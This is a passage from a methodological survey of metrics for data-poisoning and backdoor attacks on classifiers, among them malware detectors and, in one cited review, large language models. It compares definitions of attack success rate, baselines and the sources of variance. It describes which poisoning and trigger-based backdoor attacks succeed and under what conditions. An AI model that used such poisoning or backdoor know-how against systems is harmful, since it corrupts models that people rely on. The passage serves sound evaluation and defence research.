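The MNIST figures are odd if the accuracy claim covers them as well. Since the ten digits are about equally common, a mean recall of 57% implies an accuracy of about 57%. The general claim of 90% may not include this model, just as the claim of 75% for recall doesn't. Another possibility is that the thesis averages the accuracies of ten yes-or-no problems. An error rate of 43% would then give 1 − 2 × 0.43/10, or 91.4%, which is above 90%. In that case, the gap between accuracy and F1 would say more about how Paracha calculated accuracy than about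 damage to particular classes. (The thesis also gives an F1 of 7.80% for decision trees next to a recall of 78.20%, which must be a misprint.)

### A stable F1 and a blind detector

The largest gap between F1 and attack success comes from a two-class problem, separating malicious from harmless Windows programs. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used F1 for the malicious class only, not an average over classes. They added adversarial malware (malicious programs modified to look harmless to a detector) to the training set and labelled some or all of it as harmless. They measured F1 on an unmodified test set. On a separate set of adversarial programs, they measured the evasion rate, which is the share that the detector classifies as harmless.

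In the dataset organized by malware family, the clean detector had an F1 of 0.9960 and missed 26.13% of the adversarial programs. When mislabelled programs made up 0.5% of the training data, the detector missed 92.8% of the adversarial programs, but F1 was still 0.9960. When they made up 20%, F1 fell only to 0.9913.

F1 stayed high because the test set contained no adversarial programs, so macro-F1 or balanced accuracy on the same test set would not have revealed the failure either. If half of the malicious test files had been adversarial, and the detector had kept its precision and its recall on ordinary malware, poisoning would have lowered recall from about 87% to 53% and F1 from about 0.93 to 0.69.

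The clean F1 also poorly predicts how the detector performs on other malware. When Košťál and Jureček tested the same detector on their second dataset, which is organized by type of malware, F1 was 0.4317 and recall was 27.5%. They attribute the high original score to the many similar files in the first dataset. A detector trained on the second dataset had a more plausible clean F1 of 0.9871, but it already missed 72.9% of the adversarial programs before poisoning, so poisoning could add at most 27.1 percentage points to the evasion rate.

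### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Some researchers prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between true and predicted labels. For two classes, with TN for true negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every prediction is right and −1 when every prediction is wrong. A value of 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the true labels. If the model assigns every point to one class, the denominator is zero, and evaluators set MCC to 0 by convention.

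Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, report both accuracy and MCC for eight two-class datasets. They added poisoned points to the training set and averaged the results over five random splits. These are the losses when the added points amounted to 15% of the clean training set:

| Dataset | Share of larger class | Fall in accuracy | Fall in MCC | Ratio |
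|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 56% | 0.218 | 0.442 | 2.0 |
| Biopsy | 65% | 0.074 | 0.158 | 2.1 |
| OJ | 61% | 0.079 | 0.176 | 2.2 |
| Ionosphere | 64% | 0.094 | 0.258 | 2.7 |
| Spambase | 61% | 0.265 | 0.744 | 2.8 |
| fgl | 68% | 0.172 | 0.685 | 4.0 |
| College | 73% | 0.185 | 0.779 | 4.2 |
| Smarket | 52% | 0.003 | −0.022 | – |

Moreira Costa and colleagues note that MCC falls more than accuracy and reveals effects that accuracy hides. Part of the difference is due to scale, because MCC runs from −1 to 1 and accuracy from 0 to 1. When two classes are equally common and have equal error rates, MCC equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so any fall in accuracy appears twice as large in MCC. On Banknote, Biopsy and OJ, MCC falls about twice as much as accuracy, so it adds little to what accuracy already shows.

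On the College dataset, which contains records on 777 universities, the poisoned models had an average MCC close to zero. A model that assigned every university to the larger class would also have an MCC of zero, but its accuracy would be 73% and the F1 of that class would be 0.84. Macro-F1 would be 0.42, because the smaller class would have an F1 of zero. The failure of such a model would therefore be visible in its MCC and macro-F1, but not in the F1 of the larger class alone.

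Smarket, a stock-market dataset, is an exception because the clean model was right only 51.2% of the time. That is hardly better than chance, so the model had almost no predictive skill for poisoning to reduce. The slight rise in MCC is well within the variation between splits.

These two-class results don't carry over to a rare class in a larger problem. MCC has a standard extension to *K* classes. With *N* test points, *c* correct predictions, row totals *t*(*k*) and column totals *p*(*k*), it is

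MCC = [*N* × *c* − Σ *t*(*k*) × *p*(*k*)] / √[(*N*² − Σ *t*(*k*)²)(*N*² − Σ *p*(*k*)²)]

In the running example, this gives 0.881 for the clean model and 0.849 for the poisoned one, a fall of 3.2 points compared with 13.2 for macro-F1. The formula counts test points instead of giving each class an equal share, so the 80 members of D have little effect on the result. It also depends only on the diagonal and the totals, so it gives the same value for the alternative table, where the model labels 22 fewer members of D as C.

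## Global and targeted attack success rate

Accuracy, macro-F1 and MCC measure the quality of a model's predictions. An attack success rate measures how often the attacker gets the result they want. A global attack success rate covers the whole test set and usually counts any wrong label as a success. A targeted rate is limited to certain points, a specific wrong label, or both.

Definitions of global and targeted attack success rate vary between papers, so readers have to check the formula in each one. For the attack in the running example, reasonable definitions give values from 2.4 percentage points to 90%.

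### The general form

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, give a formula that covers many of these definitions and also works for ordinary classifiers. They reviewed 65 papers and found few standard metrics across tasks and domains.

The evaluator chooses *n* test points and a success function *F*, which gives each point a score from 0 (failure) to 1 (success). The attack success rate is the average score:

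attack success rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *F*(*y*, *p*)

As before, *y* is a point's true label, *p* is the poisoned model's prediction and *t* is the label the attacker wants. *F* is 1 when *p* ≠ *y* for an untargeted attack, or when *p* = *t* for a targeted attack, and 0 otherwise. Values between 0 and 1 are useful for text, where the evaluator might score how toxic an output is. An average of 0.5 could then mean that half the outputs are extremely toxic or that all are moderately toxic.

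The chosen points can carry a trigger or be ordinary test points, so the formula fits both backdoors and label flipping. As printed, the formula also applies the attacker's label change to the test points. For an untargeted attack, the evaluator must keep the true labels instead, or a correct prediction would count as a success.

The choice of test points can matter as much as the choice of *F*. For the poisoned model in the running example, the untargeted rate is 10.0% over the whole test set and 90% over class D.

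The formula uses only the poisoned model's predictions. When applied to the clean model, which nobody has attacked, it still gives a "success rate" of 7.6% over the whole test set and 30% over class D. Some definitions therefore use the clean model as a baseline.

### Global rates

Let *q* be the clean model's prediction, *N* the number of test points, and # the number of test points that meet a condition. The "no effect" column gives the value for a poisoned model that makes the same predictions as the clean one.

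| Global rate | Formula | No effect | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error after poisoning | #(*p* ≠ *y*) / *N* | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| Increase in error | [#(*p* ≠ *y*) − #(*q* ≠ *y*)] / *N* | 0 | 2.4 points |
| Correct predictions lost | #(*q* = *y* and *p* ≠ *y*) / #(*q* = *y*) | 0% | 5.2% |

Defining attack success rate as the error after poisoning makes it 1 minus the poisoned model's accuracy, so it adds no information to accuracy. This definition is most misleading on hard tasks. The clean model was right only 51.2% of the time on the stock-market dataset Smarket, so the success rate would be 48.8% before any attack.

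The increase in error removes that problem by subtracting the clean model's error. It equals the fall in accuracy, so it also has the weaknesses of accuracy. A point can contribute to it in only two ways. A new error is a point that the clean model got right and the poisoned model gets wrong, and a repaired error is the reverse. Points that both models get wrong cancel out, even if the wrong label has changed. Over all test points, then:

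increase in error = (new errors − repaired errors) / *N*

In the running example, the attack causes 48 new errors in class D and corrects 24 errors in class C. The error rate rises by (48 − 24)/1,000, or 2.4 percentage points.

Poisoning can correct as many errors as it introduces, so that the increase in error is zero. In the bell-curve example where accuracy stays at 67.1%, poisoning changes 17.1% of all points from right to wrong, which is 25.4% of the clean model's correct predictions.

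The share of correct predictions lost counts only the new errors. The clean model in the running example gets 924 points right, and the poisoned model gets 48 of them wrong, which is 5.2%. The figure of 48 assumes that no points within a class moved in the opposite direction to the overall change. The confusion matrices can't confirm this because they don't identify individual points. Both models misclassify 10 members of A, for example, but these could be the same 10 points or 10 different ones. Without that assumption, there could be up to 84 new errors, or 9.1%. An evaluator who wants this measure has to save both models' predictions for every test point.

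The share of correct predictions lost cannot be negative, and it is rarely zero, because even retraining on clean data changes some predictions. A small positive value is therefore weak evidence that the poisoning had an effect.

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) uses the increase in error as the success rate for indiscriminate attacks. Its method makes small changes to training images and leaves the labels correct. On CIFAR-10 it raised the overall error by only a few percentage points, while attacks on a few chosen images had success rates of 10% or more. These figures are in different units. A three-point increase in error on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is a net increase of 300 errors. A 30% success rate for attacks on single images means that three in ten attempts gave the chosen image the desired label.

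### Targeted rates

Let *s* be the source class. In the running example, the source class is D and the target class is C.

| Targeted rate | Formula | No effect | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source points assigned to the target class | #(*y* = *s* and *p* = *t*) / #(*y* = *s*) | 30% | 90% |
| Increase in that share | [#(*y* = *s* and *p* = *t*) − #(*y* = *s* and *q* = *t*)] / #(*y* = *s*) | 0 | 60 points |
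| Correct source predictions redirected | #(*y* = *q* = *s* and *p* = *t*) / #(*y* = *q* = *s*) | 0% | 85.7% |
| Points outside the target class assigned to it | #(*y* ≠ *t* and *p* = *t*) / #(*y* ≠ *t*) | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The poisoned model's pair confusion rate is the share of source points it assigns to the target class. It measures how likely the model is to label a member of the source class D as the target class C, but not how much of that confusion the attacker caused.

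Subtracting the clean rate isolates the attacker's contribution, but the largest possible increase depends on that rate. An attack on D and C can add at most 70 points, while an attack on a pair that the clean model never confuses can add 100. An increase of 60 points is therefore closer to complete success for D and C than for two dissimilar classes.

To allow for this, the evaluator can restrict the rate to source points that the clean model classified correctly. In the running example, the poisoned model assigns 48 of these 56 points to C, or 85.7%. This again assumes that individual points moved in only one direction. If the 8 members of D that the poisoned model gets right were all among the 24 that the clean model got wrong, the rate would be 100%.

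This measure can be computed from very few examples. If the clean model correctly classified only 8 of the 80 members of D, each of those 8 would change the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The choice of clean model also matters, since a model from another training run could classify a different set of examples correctly.

The last rate in the table covers all 880 points outside class C. The clean model assigns 24 of them to C, and the poisoned model assigns 72. This rate is the right measure if the attacker wants the model to assign as many inputs as possible to C. For an attack on one source class, the rate stays low even if the attack succeeds completely. D has only 80 members, so an attack that affects no other class cannot raise the rate above 9.1%.

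This rate can be the same for an attack on D and for one that draws points from several classes. The alternative confusion matrix in the discussion of macro-F1 also gives 72 out of 880, although 22 of the 72 points belong to A and B.

### Pairs that the clean model already confuses

Using the pair confusion rate without a baseline is riskiest for classes that look alike. In the bell-curve model with means at −0.25 and +0.25, even the best threshold misclassifies 40.1% of each class, so an attack with no effect would have a success rate of 40.1%.

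An uncorrected attack success rate, which includes errors the clean model already made, can also make equally strong attacks look very different. In the federated-learning experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, the milder attacks on dogs and airplanes each lowered recall by about 6 points, but the clean model already confused far more dogs with cats than airplanes with birds. If all the additional errors went to the target class, the uncorrected rates would be 26.1% for dogs and 7.9% for airplanes, so the attack on dogs would seem more than three times as successful.

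Dahme's success rate for trucks that became cars is also uncorrected, which does little harm if the clean rate was really about zero.

The reliability of a corrected attack success rate depends on the baseline subtracted from it. *Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for SecML-Torch, a software library that tests models against attacks, swaps the labels of half the 0s and half the 1s among 10,000 MNIST training images, then trains a small neural network on the result. This network classified 89.4% of the test 0s as 1s, compared with 9.4% for a network that the tutorial calls normal, an increase of 80.0 points.

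Oddly, overall accuracy rose from 72.4% to 81.6%, so the increase in error is −9.2 points. The likely reason is that the tutorial's code trains the "normal" network on images left over from an earlier backdoor experiment, where 20% of the training images carry a trigger and the label 1, so the comparison is between two poisoned models. The extra 1 labels probably made the "normal" network predict 1 too often, which would explain why it recognized every test 1 and may have raised its 9.4% rate for 0s. With a clean baseline, the increase in that rate could be anywhere up to 89.4 points.

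The label swap had much less effect in the opposite direction. The poisoned network classified only 7.9% of the 1s as 0s, although the code had relabelled half the examples of each digit. When exactly half the labels are wrong, neither label has a majority, so small random differences in training can determine which one the network learns. In this run, the network mostly predicted 1 for both digits.

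### Class-oriented attacks

*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, by Bingyin Zhao and Yingjie Lao, reports both a global and a targeted rate for one of its two attacks, which tries to make the model assign every input to a single class, called the supplanter class. The global rate is the test error, and the targeted rate is the change-to-target rate. According to their formula, the change-to-target rate is the share of points outside the supplanter class that the poisoned model assigns to it, minus the same share for the clean model. With C as the supplanter class, the running example gives (72 − 24)/880, or 5.5 percentage points.

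In one experiment, researchers took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training it on only one poisoned image. They repeated this with different wrong labels and averaged the results. Their baseline attack changed only the image's label.

| Attack | Test error | Change-to-target rate |
|---|---|---|
| Class-oriented | 78.87% | 79.20% |
| Label change only | 27.44% | 16.30% |

A test error of 78.87% shows that the model is nearly useless, since random guessing would give 90%. The change-to-target rate shows that most of the errors go to the class the attacker chose. A model that spreads its mistakes evenly over all the classes could have the same test error. Such a model would be enough for an attacker who only wants to disable the classifier, but not for one who, as in Zhao and Lao's example, wants a military system to detect missiles everywhere.

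However, the reported rates do not seem to follow the printed formula. Zhao and Lao describe an attack that raised the change-to-target rate from 10% to about 60%, but under their formula the rate is always zero before an attack. In another experiment, the poisoned model had the same test error as the clean model, 18.95%, yet the change-to-target rate was still 10.35%.

Each CIFAR-10 class makes up about a tenth of the images, so a working model assigns about 10% of all test images to any given class. The reported figures, 79.20% for the class-oriented attack and 16.30% for the baseline attack, are probably the share of all test images assigned to the supplanter class, including its own members. If all of those members keep their correct label, about 77% of the other images receive the supplanter label after the class-oriented attack, and about 7% after the baseline attack. This adjustment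 more than halves the baseline figure, and part of the remaining 7% would occur without poisoning. The class-oriented attack is far stronger whether or not the reported figures include the supplanter class's own members.

This ambiguity hardly matters on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, because each class makes up only about 0.1% of the images. In the same kind of test on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.87% to 6.73% and the change-to-target rate was 85.60%, so about 92% of the wrong predictions went to the supplanter class.

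The attacker has unusual power in these experiments because the poisoned image is the only data in the final round of training. In most poisoning studies, the attacker controls a small part of the training set.

### Recall as a measure of success

Zhao and Lao's other attack is meant to ruin the model's performance on a victim class without affecting the other classes. They measure it by the change-from-target rate, which is the fall in a class's recall. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the results use positive numbers for a fall.) In the running example, the rate is 60 points for D and −20 points for C. The rate can't exceed the class's clean recall, which is 70% for D.

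In one test, Zhao and Lao compared their attack with two kinds of label flipping. The victim class was trucks, and they poisoned half of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in the final training round. The last column is calculated from their results, assuming the ten classes are equally common.

| Attack | Fall in truck recall | Largest fall in another class | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-oriented | 51.1 points | 5.3 points | 5.5 points |
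| Flip the labels of all poisoned images | 18.4 points | 32.7 points | 14–15 points |
| Flip only the labels of poisoned trucks | 8.0 points | 2.7 points | 0.3 points |

(The accuracy figure for flipping all the labels is a range because the main text and the appendix give different values for airplanes.)

The global and targeted rates rank these attacks differently. Flipping every label reduces accuracy almost three times as much as the class-oriented attack, but does only about a third as much damage to the classification of trucks. An evaluator who compared the attacks by their increase in overall error would wrongly conclude that flipping every label is the greater threat to truck classification.

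Like recall, the change-from-target rate does not depend on which wrong class the model predicts. The attackers relabelled trucks as airplanes in the training data, but a test truck classified as a ship counts as much as one classified as an airplane.

*WeiDetect* (Sameera, Vinod and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defense for federated learning in network intrusion detection, also reports the recall of the attacked class, alongside the F1 of the whole model. On a dataset with four kinds of network traffic, when 15% of the participants were malicious and had poisoned 10% of their samples, recall fell from 76.1% to 3.6% and F1 fell from 89.8% to 76.0%. At least 96.4% of the attacked class's test samples were therefore mislabeled, but recall doesn't show how they were distributed among the other three classes.

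Sameera and colleagues call the attacked class the "target class", but in label flipping that term usually means the class whose label the attacker wants. In the running example, the attack lowers the recall of D and raises the recall of C, so a reader who confuses the two meanings would interpret a change in "target-class recall" backwards. In their label-flipping experiments, Sameera and colleagues also call the attacked class the victim class and the source class.

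"Error-specific" also has different meanings in different papers. Muñoz-González and colleagues use it for attacks that seek a particular wrong label, Zhao and Lao for attacks on one victim class, and Huang and colleagues for indiscriminate attacks on one class, such as birds.

### Single inputs

When the attacker targets one input, each attack either succeeds or fails. The success rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and each attempt involves training a new model.

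In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model gives the chosen image the attacker's label, not just any wrong label. They attacked ten images for each pair of classes and trained six networks with different random seeds for each image, for a total of 60 attempts per pair. With 1% of the training set poisoned, success rates were between 40% and 90%, depending on the pair of classes and the type of network.

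They also tested an attacker who only wants to prevent the correct label, such as someone trying to avoid recognition by a face-identification system, so any misclassification counts as a success. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded in 100% of attempts on a bird and 95% on an airplane. The wrong labels were spread over several classes, and none had a clear majority, so the success rate for any particular label would have been no more than about half.

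In another attack with the same poisoning rate, the attackers spread the poisoned images over all ten classes and tried to give a bird a specific wrong label. They succeeded in 40–50% of attempts on average. This goal was harder than that of the attack that succeeded every time, so the lower rate does not mean that the attack was half as strong.

Huang and colleagues also tried all 100 combinations of a poisoned class and an attacked class. In ten of these, the two classes are the same, so the label the attack tries to produce is the correct one. They point out that high success rates in these cases are trivial. An average over all 100 would count some correct predictions as successful attacks.

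*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) also counts an attack as successful only if the model predicts the attacker's chosen label. It averages success over random trials, each with a new target, a new label and a new starting point for training. A single-image attack can only score 0% or 100% in a trial, while a backdoor is tested on 1,000 images with the trigger and can score anything in between. An average of 50% therefore means that half of the single-image attacks failed, but for backdoors it could mean that every attack worked on half of its images.

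### Subpopulations and thresholds

An attack on a group of inputs can have partial success, but some researchers convert the result into a yes or no with a threshold. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* gives the general form of its 50% rule, in which an attack on a group *P* succeeds if

#(*x* in *P* and *p* = *t*) / #(*x* in *P*) ≥ *r*

where *x* is a point and *r* is the threshold. In earlier experiments Rose, Suya and Evans had required 100%, but then a few unusual points often determined how difficult a group was to attack. They study only two-class problems, where giving a point the target label is the same as misclassifying it. With more classes, the evaluator would have to decide whether other wrong labels count.

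If the group is class D and the target label is C, the attack in the running example succeeds at a threshold of 50% but fails at 95%, because the poisoned model assigns 90% of the group to C. The clean model assigns 30% of the group to C, so neither threshold would be met without the attack.

A threshold makes it easy to compare how many poisoned points different groups require, but it discards information about the size of the effect. An attack that raises a group's rate from 49% to 51% counts as a success, while one that raises it from 0% to 49% counts as a failure. Measuring the highest error an attacker can achieve at each poisoning rate would show the difference between these two attacks. Rose and colleagues mention this alternative but leave it to future work.

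### Inputs with a trigger

The success rate of a backdoor attack is usually the share of test points from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. Khan and Abusaqer use this definition.

Some evaluators include samples that already belong to the target class, which inflates the attack success rate. SecML-Torch's tutorial adds a white square to all 1,000 test images, counts how many the model classifies as 1, and reports a success rate of 43.0%. Judging from the tutorial's other results, 126 of these images really show a 1. If the model classified all of those correctly, it misclassified 304 of the other 874 images as 1, or 34.8%. Against a perfect classifier that ignored the square, the attack would have a success rate of 12.6% under the tutorial's definition, and 0% if the 1s were excluded.

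Even 34.8% may overstate the backdoor's effect. The same model classified only 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, so it probably misclassifies some of them as 1 without the square.

The range of source classes also affects the attack success rate. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) includes one test with triggered images from a single source category and another in which the attacker wants images from any category to receive the target label. The paper uses "attack success rate" for both, but the second goal is harder because the trigger has to work on many kinds of images.

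For the second test, the paper gives random chance as 5%, the success rate of a model that guesses among 20 categories. A trained classifier makes fewer mistakes. The model was right on 88.5% of clean images, so each of the 19 wrong labels would appear, on average, on only about 0.6% of the images from other categories (11.5% divided by 19). Subtracting 5% would therefore understate the backdoor's effect, unless the clean model favored the target category.

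## Choosing targets, controls and repetitions

Two evaluators can report very different success rates for the same attack, even with the same formula, because each rate is an average over the inputs, labels and training runs that evaluator chose.

### What the average covers

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* reports a success rate of 69.3% (deviation 14.8 points) in its multi-class test with triggered images from a single source category. In its other multi-class test, which used triggered images from every category except the target, the rate was 30.7% (deviation 6.3 points), compared with the paper's chance level of 5%. A reader who saw only the first result might assume that the trigger worked on any image.

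The 69.3% is an average over ten pairs of categories, with a deviation of 14.8 points. Each category had only 50 validation images, but choosing 50 images at random would produce a deviation of only about 6.5 points, so most of the variation must come from elsewhere. The paper's explanation is that some categories are easier to attack than others. The 14.8 points indicate how far the result for another pair might be from the average. The average is less uncertain. If 14.8 is the standard deviation over the ten pairs, the standard error of the average is 14.8/√10, or 4.7 points.

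Huang and colleagues tested 100 combinations of a poisoned and an attacked CIFAR-10 class. To make this feasible, they trained on a tenth of the dataset and poisoned 10% of that. They attacked five images per combination and trained two networks for each image. The attack could succeed for every pair of classes. Trucks were the hardest images to attack and frogs the easiest. Altered trucks also made the weakest poison, while cars, cats, deer, frogs and horses tied for the strongest. The two pairs in their main experiments, poisoned dogs against birds and poisoned frogs against airplanes, were about average, so those results don't seem to depend on a lucky choice of classes.

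The grid is too coarse for a detailed ranking. Each rate comes from ten attempts, so one attempt changes it by 10 percentage points. All the attacks on trucks also used the same five truck images, which may simply have been difficult. When Huang and colleagues used poisoned frogs against 20 different airplanes, success varied widely from one airplane to the next. They concluded that the particular image matters more than the pair of classes.

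### Easy and hard targets

Xu and colleagues object to averaging over random targets mainly because of this variation. They used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes, tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight networks for each combination of airplane and label, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the 900 combinations succeeded in all eight runs, and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them, so the average doesn't reliably predict the result for any particular airplane.

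Their predictor of difficulty is how reliably clean networks classify an image during training. For *M* networks, each checked after every one of *N* epochs (passes through the training data), the score of image *x* is:

ergodic prediction accuracy = #(correct predictions of *x*) / (*M* × *N*)

On CIFAR-10, *M* was 100 and *N* was 40. An image whose predicted label keeps changing during training is probably close to a boundary between classes, so a few poisoned examples can move it across. One car with a score of 0.9988 received the attacker's label in 22.22% of attempts, and another with a score of 0.6775 received it in 90.28%.

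Clean errors explain only part of the gap between the success rates for the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring airplanes (93.83% and 47.28%). Each rate is an average over nine wrong labels, and a clean network can give an image only one of them. Without an attack, the average could be at most one in nine, or 11.1%, much less than the 46.6-point gap.

A test with transfer learning is even more convincing. In transfer learning, a developer reuses a network trained on other data and trains only its final layer on the new task. For this test, Xu and colleagues kept only images that all 100 clean networks classified correctly at the end of training. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded on 94.7% of the low-scoring images and 49.8% of the high-scoring ones. Feature collision, an older attack, succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

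The score is much less useful between these extremes. In a random sample of 200 images from one class, its correlation with success was −0.511 for bullseye polytope but only −0.144 for gradient matching, where it accounted for about 2% of the variation in success. It also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. In one test there, gradient matching succeeded in 65.6% of attempts against high-scoring images and 25.0% of attempts against low-scoring ones, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for stable training.

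Difficulty also depends on the label the attacker wants. Averaged over 100 birds, success ranged from 60% for the hardest label to 84% for the easiest. The score above cannot predict this because it is the same for every wrong label, so Xu and colleagues add a measure called poisoning distance. They take a clean model with parameters *w*, calculate the gradient *g* of its loss on image *x* with the attacker's label *t*, and find the smallest step that produces this label:

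δ = min{η > 0 : the model with parameters *w* − η*g* labels *x* as *t*}

A larger δ should mean a harder attack. In eight of the ten classes, the average δ was larger for the hardest label than for the easiest. A lower bound on the share of poisoned data needed to reach the altered parameters also put these two labels in the right order in eight classes. The comparison excludes 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label because the clean model already predicted the attacker's label.

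Testing only a large poisoning budget can hide differences in how vulnerable targets are. With 1% of the training data poisoned, attacks on high-scoring dog images succeeded in 96.3% of attempts, and attacks on low-scoring ones in 98.8%. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest images, arguing that an attack that works only on easy ones does not represent the real threat. This makes sense if the attacker needs one particular input misclassified, such as a photograph of his own face. But an attacker who can choose among thousands of inputs will choose an easy one, so the developer's worst case is then the success rate on the easiest images. Reporting the whole distribution of success rates covers both kinds of attacker.

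### Six attacks under one protocol

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared six attacks that earlier researchers had tested under very different conditions. They first recreated the original tests for four of the attacks as closely as they could. They then tested all six with the same randomly chosen target images, the same number of poisoned images, and the same limit on how much an attacker could alter each image.

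For transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 25 of 2,500 training images and either knew the network or did not. For training from scratch, the attacker altered 500 of 50,000. Each rate in the last three columns comes from at least 100 trials:

| Attack | Recreated original test | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 16% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
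| Convex polytope | 88% | 24% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26.0% |

(For the hidden-trigger backdoor trained from scratch, the paper prints 2.7%, but its results for three networks are 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.7%.)

Four attacks with original success rates between 69% and 92% reached at most 24% under the common rules. Schwarzschild and colleagues traced some of the decline by changing one condition at a time. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when they replaced an old type of network with a more modern one, and to 7% when they mirrored the target image before testing.

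Experiments with training sets of different sizes are not comparable just because they use the same poisoning rate. When the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images at a constant poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%.

The averages in the last column also combine very different networks. Witches' Brew succeeded in 45% of trials on one type of network, 25% on another and 8% on a third.

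Some of the lowest rates may not be due to poisoning. The known transfer-learning network had a clean accuracy of about 80.4%, so on average it gave each wrong label to about 2.2% of images (19.6% divided by nine wrong labels). Unless the researchers excluded images that the clean network misclassified, success rates of 2% and 3% are about what one would expect without an attack.

The choice of class pair affected attack success less in Schwarzschild and colleagues' comparison than their claim of a dramatic change suggests. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials on random pairs and 80% on the pair from its original paper. For convex polytope, the rates were 88% and 83%. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so the five-point difference for convex polytope is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

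Xu and colleagues took their attacks and the 1% budget for CIFAR-10 from this benchmark, but they changed which targets count. The benchmark's random targets improved on the fixed pairs of earlier work because every attack faced the same varied set. In the transfer-learning test, where the two set-ups are similar, the benchmark's average success rates of 16% for feature collision and 85% for bullseye polytope lie between the rates Xu and colleagues found for hard and easy images.

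Gradient matching had a 45% success rate in Witches' Brew, and Xu and colleagues later reported 78.94% on the same type of network. For that figure, they attacked only airplanes and trained for 40 epochs instead of 200, so the difference doesn't show that the attack has become stronger.

### What changes without an attack

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting parameters and the order of the examples. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) calls the resulting disagreement between models churn. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks trained on the same data by the same procedure gave different labels to a substantial share of images. Churn was higher among misclassified images but also affected correctly classified ones.

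An evaluator can measure this effect by training another clean model with a new random seed and calculating its attack success rate as if it were poisoned. In the running example, the poisoned model misclassifies 5.2% of the points that the clean model got right. If a second clean model misclassified 3% of them, poisoning would account for about 2.2 percentage points. If it misclassified 5%, this measure would show almost no sign of an attack.

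The targeted rate would still show one. If the second clean model assigned 28 members of D to C instead of 24, the rate would rise by 5 points, compared with 60 for the poisoned model. Several clean retrainings would give a better estimate of both baselines, since a single retraining could be unusual.

A different control tests which part of the attacker's change causes the damage. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied models that classify a row of a table by reading a set of labelled rows, without training on them. The attacker replaced one to five of the labelled rows with exact copies of the row under attack, each with the wrong label. In the control, the same copies had the correct label. Alparslan also tested three ordinary models trained on the altered rows.

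The experiment covered 30 two-class datasets and counted only rows that the model classified correctly before the attack. These are the shares that changed to the wrong label after the attacker inserted a single copy:

| Model | Type | Predictions changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | reads labelled rows without training on them | 53% |
| TabPFN | reads labelled rows without training on them | 65% |
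| Random forest | trained | 98.7% |
| CatBoost (combined decision trees) | trained | 52% |
| Logistic regression | trained | 1.8% |

The correctly labelled copies caused only one wrong prediction across all datasets, models and numbers of copies, and none in the three trained models. The two conditions differed only in the label, so the wrong label was responsible for the damage. A single correctly labelled copy also corrected 79% of TabICL's original errors and 84% of TabPFN's.

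The control can't replace a clean retraining, because a correctly labelled copy pushes the model towards the right answer and could prevent changes that retraining alone would cause. Even if the control produces no wrong predictions, a random forest trained twice on clean data might still give different predictions each time.

### How many test points, how many training runs

Rates for small classes are uncertain even when the attack works well. One example is Dahme's success rate for trucks, which was apparently 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. The usual 95% interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], would run from 88% to 102%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

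[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 37 out of 39, this gives an interval of about 83% to 99%. Dahme's three training runs don't narrow it, because all three models would have classified the same 39 trucks. Extra runs only show how much the result on those trucks varies with the seed.

Variation between test points and variation between training runs are separate problems, and either can be larger. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) combined ten selections of bike-share data with ten training seeds. Changing the data affected the test error much more than changing the seed.

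Whether an attack on a single image succeeds can depend on the training run. Huang and colleagues trained 300 networks on the same poisoned data, and about half of them assigned the attacker's label to the target image of a bird. When they regenerated the poisoned images with other random seeds, the distribution of results hardly changed, so nearly all the variation came from training the networks.

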